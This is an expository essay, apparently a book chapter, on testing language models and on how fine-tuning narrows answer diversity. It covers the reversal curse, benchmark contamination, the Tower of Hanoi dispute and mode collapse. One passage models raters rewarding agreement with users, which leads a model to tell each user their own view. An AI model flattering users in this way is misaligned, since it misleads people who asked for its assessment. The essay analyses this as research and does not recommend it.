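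This is to be expected if a model combines evidence from the cipher with a guess about what people usually write. Suppose its decoding favours the correct word, "mug", over "mat" by 5 to 1, but "mat" is 20 times as likely after "the cat sat on the". The combined odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of "mat". Combining evidence this way is sensible when reading text with typing errors, and people do something similar when they overlook a misprint. But a person who had time to check each letter of the cipher would get "mug".

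Reasoning traces give a model a similar opportunity. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 was still more accurate when the correct output was likely. It also used more tokens to reach unlikely answers, so a score that doesn't account for trace length would miss some of the effect. These results are two years old and show only that reasoning training did not remove the effect from one early model. They don't show how large the effect is in current models.

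In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues first described the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but not the other. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A model trained on this sentence may complete it correctly but fail to answer correctly when asked who directed the film.

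*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. In the sentence about Barrington, the director's name comes before the film's title, so the loss directly rewards the model for predicting the title from the name, but not the name from the title. People can have a similar difficulty, for example in reciting the alphabet backwards, though few would fail to reverse a simple statement they had just read about a film.

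According to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most names and facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. To address this, they also train on reversed text, keeping names and titles intact: "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than models trained normally with the same amount of computation. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, for instance in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

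The reversal curse concerns how a model stores what it learned in training. A model with the sentence about Barrington in its prompt can answer the reversed question by finding her name there. A model that fails without the prompt may therefore still grasp that the relation works both ways. On an ability-based account, the failure is a gap in its understanding of Barrington more than in its understanding of directing.

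### Changing a familiar task

A small change to a familiar problem may reveal that a model has learned the usual answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe a false-belief test in which someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn. She hasn't opened it, so she should believe that there is chocolate inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. The right answer changes, because she can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often answered as if she couldn't.

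In 2025 Pi and others found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag allows a person to see. This counts against the obvious explanation that the model recognised the story and repeated the standard answer. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that in those cases the model could represent the person's belief but hadn't worked out what follows from the bag being transparent. Ullman's test still found a real weakness, since nobody supplies this hint in ordinary life, but the weakness wasn't necessarily in reasoning about beliefs.

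Newer models also have trouble with some altered tasks. In one of Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then answer the new question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on the scale where chance is 0, while GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13, which is within the margin of error of chance. The test used few questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. A low score could mean that the model changed the question badly or that it answered the new question badly.

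### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A model can also fail because of a flaw in the test. In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

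To move N disks, the player first moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves in total. A method that works for three disks works for any number, but the list of moves becomes enormous. If every move has to be correct, a tiny error rate is enough to produce a collapse:

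| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99.9% reliable | Chance if each move is 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost zero | 4% |

Models can also write only a limited amount. At roughly ten tokens a move, the solution for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several of the same models wrote a short program to print the moves instead. They were highly accurate on 15 disks and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. However, programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model could have recalled one. The test therefore shows that the models could state the method, but not that they had worked it out.

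Apple's researchers mistakenly included unsolvable versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the researchers also set versions with more. A solver who understood the puzzle would have said that these versions were impossible and received no credit.

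The Apple researchers replied by limiting that analysis to fewer than six pairs, where the puzzles do have solutions, and found that the models still failed early. They also reported that giving models the method didn't improve their results on either the Tower of Hanoi or a puzzle about jumping checkers. The models failed sooner on the checkers puzzle, even though its solutions are much shorter. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives their length as (N + 1)² − 1, or 120 moves when N is 10, compared with 1,023 for the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks.

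Output limits can't explain failures on such short solutions, though they do explain why nobody should have expected a full list of moves for the largest towers. The *Comment* adds that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to choose and a shorter puzzle may require more planning. That fits the results for the checkers puzzle. The Apple researchers' results support a narrower but better-supported claim, that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out some procedures even when they had instructions. This unreliability doesn't show that the models' thinking was an illusion, since a person who lost her place after several hundred moves could still understand the puzzle.

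### When success misleads

A model may also pass a test because the answers were in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Keller and Eisenmann describe how contamination affected tests of whether models can track people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief stories, but many of those stories were probably in its training data. On newly written stories, it scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. In another study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories by hand, and GPT-4 solved about as many as a six-year-old would. Evidently, GPT-4 could do more than recall published answers, but its original scores overstated its ability.

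Programming benchmarks have the same problem as tests from psychology. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that developers long used to compare models' coding ability. OpenAI audited it and reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination makes a model look better than it is and faulty tests make it look worse, but the two errors don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the published solution may pass a faulty test that would reject a sound new one.

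Chen and colleagues link such problems to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even if no answers leak, developers who choose training data and methods to raise a particular score may teach models skills that are useful mainly on that test.

An accurate score can still mislead if people attribute it to the wrong system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out what to do. A program called a harness connects the model to the game and controls how much of the game's history the model can consult. The same model might score 60% with a harness that shows it only its latest moves, and 95% with one that also keeps notes on earlier moves.

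The model is the same in both cases, so it can't account for the difference. Each score would be a real result for the model and harness together. In the terms defined earlier, the scores belong to two embedded systems built on the same trained system. The second score measures what the model can do with good support, but attributing it to the network alone credits the network with some of the harness's work.

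### Designing a better test

An invented concept avoids some of these problems, because a model can't have memorised its definition. Suppose a number is "lopsided" if its first digit is larger than the sum of its other digits. For example, 812 is lopsided because 8 is larger than 3. A test could include the following items:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is 941 lopsided? | Yes |
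| Generate | Give a lopsided number with four different digits, none of them zero. | 8123, for example |
| Edit | Change one digit of 534 to make it lopsided. | 834, for example |
| Recognise an impossible task | Change one digit of 399 to make it lopsided. | It can't be done |
| Apply an altered rule | If the last digit had to be larger than the sum of the others, would 218 be lopsided? | Yes |
| Compare descriptions | Is a number lopsided exactly when twice its first digit is larger than the sum of all its digits? | Yes |

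The researcher would also show the model its own answers in a new conversation and ask whether they are correct, mixing in wrong answers to catch a model that approves everything. Each kind of question needs many versions because a model could guess the right answer to a single yes-or-no question. Repeating the questions shows how reliable the model is, which is separate from how diverse its answers are.

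The last question in the table comes closest to testing for more than one perspective. Adding the first digit to both sides of the original inequality shows that the two descriptions agree. A model that can move between the descriptions should be able to use one to find a mistake made with the other, as with the two proofs about odd numbers.

Success with lopsided numbers would show that a model can learn a rule from its prompt and use it in several ways. It wouldn't show that the model understands the sunk cost fallacy, which appears many times in its training data and has no exact rule. A test of a concept like that can use new cases, though not a new definition. Several experts should label the cases independently so that the researcher can exclude the ones they disagree about. People should take the same test, because otherwise nobody knows whether a score of 72% is low.

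The report of the results should state the exact model version, the harness and tools the model used, its output limit and the number of attempts it had.

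## How fine-tuning changes the range of answers

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how varied their answers are. A base model asked the same question a hundred times may give many different answers, and it usually gives fewer after fine-tuning. Whether that matters depends on which answers disappear, because a sum has one right answer, but a request for a poem has many good ones, and a question about politics may too.

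### Why a reward narrows the range

Preference tuning and accuracy-rewarded reinforcement learning both try to raise the average reward. The surest way to do that is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if another scores almost as well. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Let q(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise the average, over the new model's answers, of

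R(y) − β × log(p(y) / q(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that R(y) − β × log(p(y) / q(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

p(y) = q(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best possible model therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R / β) and rescales.

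Suppose two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, and raters happen to favour the first by 0.1. With β at 0.05, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.1 / 0.05), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 11:1, so the split becomes 92% to 8%.

| β | First answer's share if raters favour it by 0.1 | First answer's share if the rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% |
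| 0.05 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% | 60% |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that narrowing often follows from the objective itself, not from a failure of training. At a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a 0.1 lead in reward multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and concludes that it prevents collapse. The proof is sound but not very reassuring, since an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ will never appear in practice.

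The last column of the table matters for accuracy rewards, which give every correct answer the same score. If the original model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the best model under the formula keeps that ratio, although training makes both methods more common than the wrong answers.

Changing the reward can change this. GX-Chen and colleagues treat every answer above a quality threshold as equally good and give the rarer ones a small bonus. In the example, a bonus of 0.02 for the second answer produces an even split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the answer's current probability, so that each answer's final probability is proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would then have probabilities of about 53% and 47%. Both methods still depend on sensible scores.

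### Raters prefer typical text

The lead of 0.1 in the example could come from a preference for familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by writing the reward as

R(y) = true quality + α × log q(y)

where a positive α means that raters favour text the base model already finds likely. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The more typical answer still tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

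Putting this reward into the formula raises each original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are equal, the power is 2, and a 60–40 split between equally good answers becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or 69% to 31%. The measured values can't be used directly in this calculation, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log probability per token, not the log probability of the whole answer. Some of the preference for typical text may also be a preference for clear writing, since equally correct answers can differ in how helpful they are.

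### Diversity before and after preference tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning from human preferences, with β at 0.05. They gave each version 500 posts and collected 16 summaries per post.

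The preference-tuned model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and on a measure of meaning. A third measure, which counts how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Preference tuning seems to have reduced variety in how a post is described more than it reduced conflicting claims about it.

The same training improved quality. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the preference-tuned summaries, including those of news articles unlike anything in the training data. In a separate instruction-following test, the preference-tuned model's advantage was greatest on unfamiliar instructions with several steps. Kirk and colleagues found no clear loss of diversity in the instruction-following models, though they suspect their measures don't work well on long answers.

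According to the formula, a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied imitation-tuned version, but when they tried one, the summaries became even less varied. The formula describes the best possible model, and training evidently doesn't always move towards it as β changes.

Imitation fine-tuning also narrows the range of answers, before preference tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a 70-billion-parameter model's continuations of a poem differed at each stage of training, on a scale with a maximum of 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after imitation fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. About 70% of the loss therefore came before preference tuning, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain most of it. Some of the lost variety may not have been useful, since base models often produce text that doesn't fit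 the task.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Different companies' models may converge on the same answers if developers train on similar data and reward similar tastes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this convergence using 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times. They then used a separate network to turn each answer into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

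In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the paper's best-known example, answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

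In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these similarity scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

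The critics are also right that the metaphors don't form two groups, but their own count makes the models look less varied. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used a long list of rarer images. In data that Jiang's team shared with them, the river's share was 90.2%. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the models look less varied than most of the other topics would.

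Neither team asked people for metaphors, and fifty people might also mention rivers often. These comparisons between finished models also don't show how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest it could be shared data or training on other models' output.

### Asking for several answers at once

The missing answers are often easy to get back. Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and in all three examples they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and left a man called Liam. They then asked for five stories with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. The new stories included a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

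In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary request. People also noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of answers as follows:

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

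For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar result for simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o was allowed up to 100 answers and asked for all of them, it gave 93% of the correct ones, but this fell to 87% when it was also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with the probabilities (94% against 92%). Asking for probabilities may help with poems and stories, but it isn't essential to the method.

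These results show that fine-tuning made the alternatives unlikely without removing them. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. But someone who asks for one story with an ordinary prompt will probably still get one about Elara.

### Opinions

Narrowing matters more when the answers are opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) adapted methods from public opinion research to compare models' views with those of different groups. They found that text-davinci-003, a preference-tuned OpenAI model, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. A model that had learned how those groups' opinions varied would have given a lower figure.

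It isn't obvious what a model should do instead. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect a range of views. Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close the high street to cars and 40% don't.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does when someone asks about the street |
|---|---|
| Overton | Gives every reasonable view in a single answer |
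| Steerable | Answers as a shopkeeper or a cyclist would, if asked to |
| Distributional | Says "close it" in about 60 of 100 separate answers |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Preference tuning works against distributional pluralism for the reason given earlier, since a small lead in reward can raise an answer's share from 60% to 92%. Sorensen and colleagues think it could favour Overton pluralism to the extent that users like balanced answers, but say that this needs more study. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar suggestion, on the grounds that long chatbot answers typically include a few perspectives. Developers can also reward Overton pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training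 a single small model to give several perspectives in one answer.

A model that always gives the same balanced answer shows each reader both sides despite having no answer diversity, whereas a distributional model gives diverse answers that each show only one side. Someone studying public opinion might want the distributional model, but a resident deciding how to vote would be better off with the balanced one.

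Raters may also reward agreement with the user. Suppose a model is evenly split about the high street, and raters favour answers that match the user's stated opinion by 0.1. With β at 0.05, each user has an 88% chance of hearing their own view under the formula. If the users are also evenly split, the model's answers will be too, so a researcher who pooled them would find no narrowing. This differs from steerable pluralism because the users asked what the model thought and did not ask it to adopt their view.

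The strength of this pressure depends on who or what supplies the preferences. Preference tuning suppressed sycophancy in Olmo 3, but the preferred answers came from a larger model, so the result is little evidence of what human raters reward. An accuracy check doesn't reward agreeing with a user who is wrong, but it can't score an opinion about a high street.

### The dispute over many attempts

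For problems with a checkable answer, the argument is about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. The measure is known as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success is

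1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After fine-tuning, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts allowed | Base model, average over A and B | Trained model, average over A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, fine-tuned models are far more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but their base models solve more problems when both get many attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its fine-tuned version when both had 128 attempts.

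Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since someone who guesses ten times on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is also unlikely to work in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. Training a model to imitate traces from a stronger model did increase the number of problems it could solve, however many attempts it was allowed.

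The trained models must have lost problems because of how training proceeds, not because of the reward itself. Under the formula, right answers become more likely relative to wrong ones for every problem the base model can ever solve, so B should become easier too. But if the program samples eight attempts at B, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail and B contributes no training signal. Meanwhile, training on A changes the same network and may make the solution to B rarer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the collapse to overtraining.

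If the training method is at fault, better training should help, and later work with longer training reached a different conclusion from Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that a model can go beyond its base model when trained with a curriculum. A curriculum could plausibly help because a model that first improves on easier problems is more likely to solve B occasionally, and it can then learn from those successes. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model with more training would overtake its base model. Their mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the run described above used 2,000 training problems, so the results don't set a limit for the much larger systems of 2026.

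The measure also can't distinguish a lost ability from a rare one. If training had reduced the success rate on B to 0.1% instead of zero, the model would still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. A base model's 2% success rate is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. A checker can do that for a program, but a person with an unsolved problem may not be able to.

### Variety between answers and debate within one

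All of these measurements compare separate answers, so they don't show how many perspectives a model considers before giving each one. Suppose a model is asked 100 times to add the first four odd numbers. Before training, it uses algebra in 60 traces and the layered square in 40, and goes straight to the answer each time. After training, it starts every trace with algebra, questions the "−1", checks it against the square and answers 16. The traces no longer differ in method, but each now contains two methods and an objection. A researcher could therefore report a loss or a gain in perspectives, depending on whether they measured diversity between answers or debate within each trace.

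Debate can make answers less varied. If some earlier traces omitted the 1 and answered 15, a trace that corrects the mistake changes the answer to 16. Few people would want to keep the wrong answers for the sake of variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too little diversity produces repetitive responses and too much produces random, unhelpful ones. For example, two patients who ask about the same drug should get the same maximum dose.

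A reward is a single number, so a reward advantage of 0.1 narrows the range of answers by the same amount whether the favoured answer is more accurate or merely more familiar. Developers who want a model to give consistent answers about doses and write inventive poems have to distinguish between the two kinds of request, either through what they reward or through the prompt.
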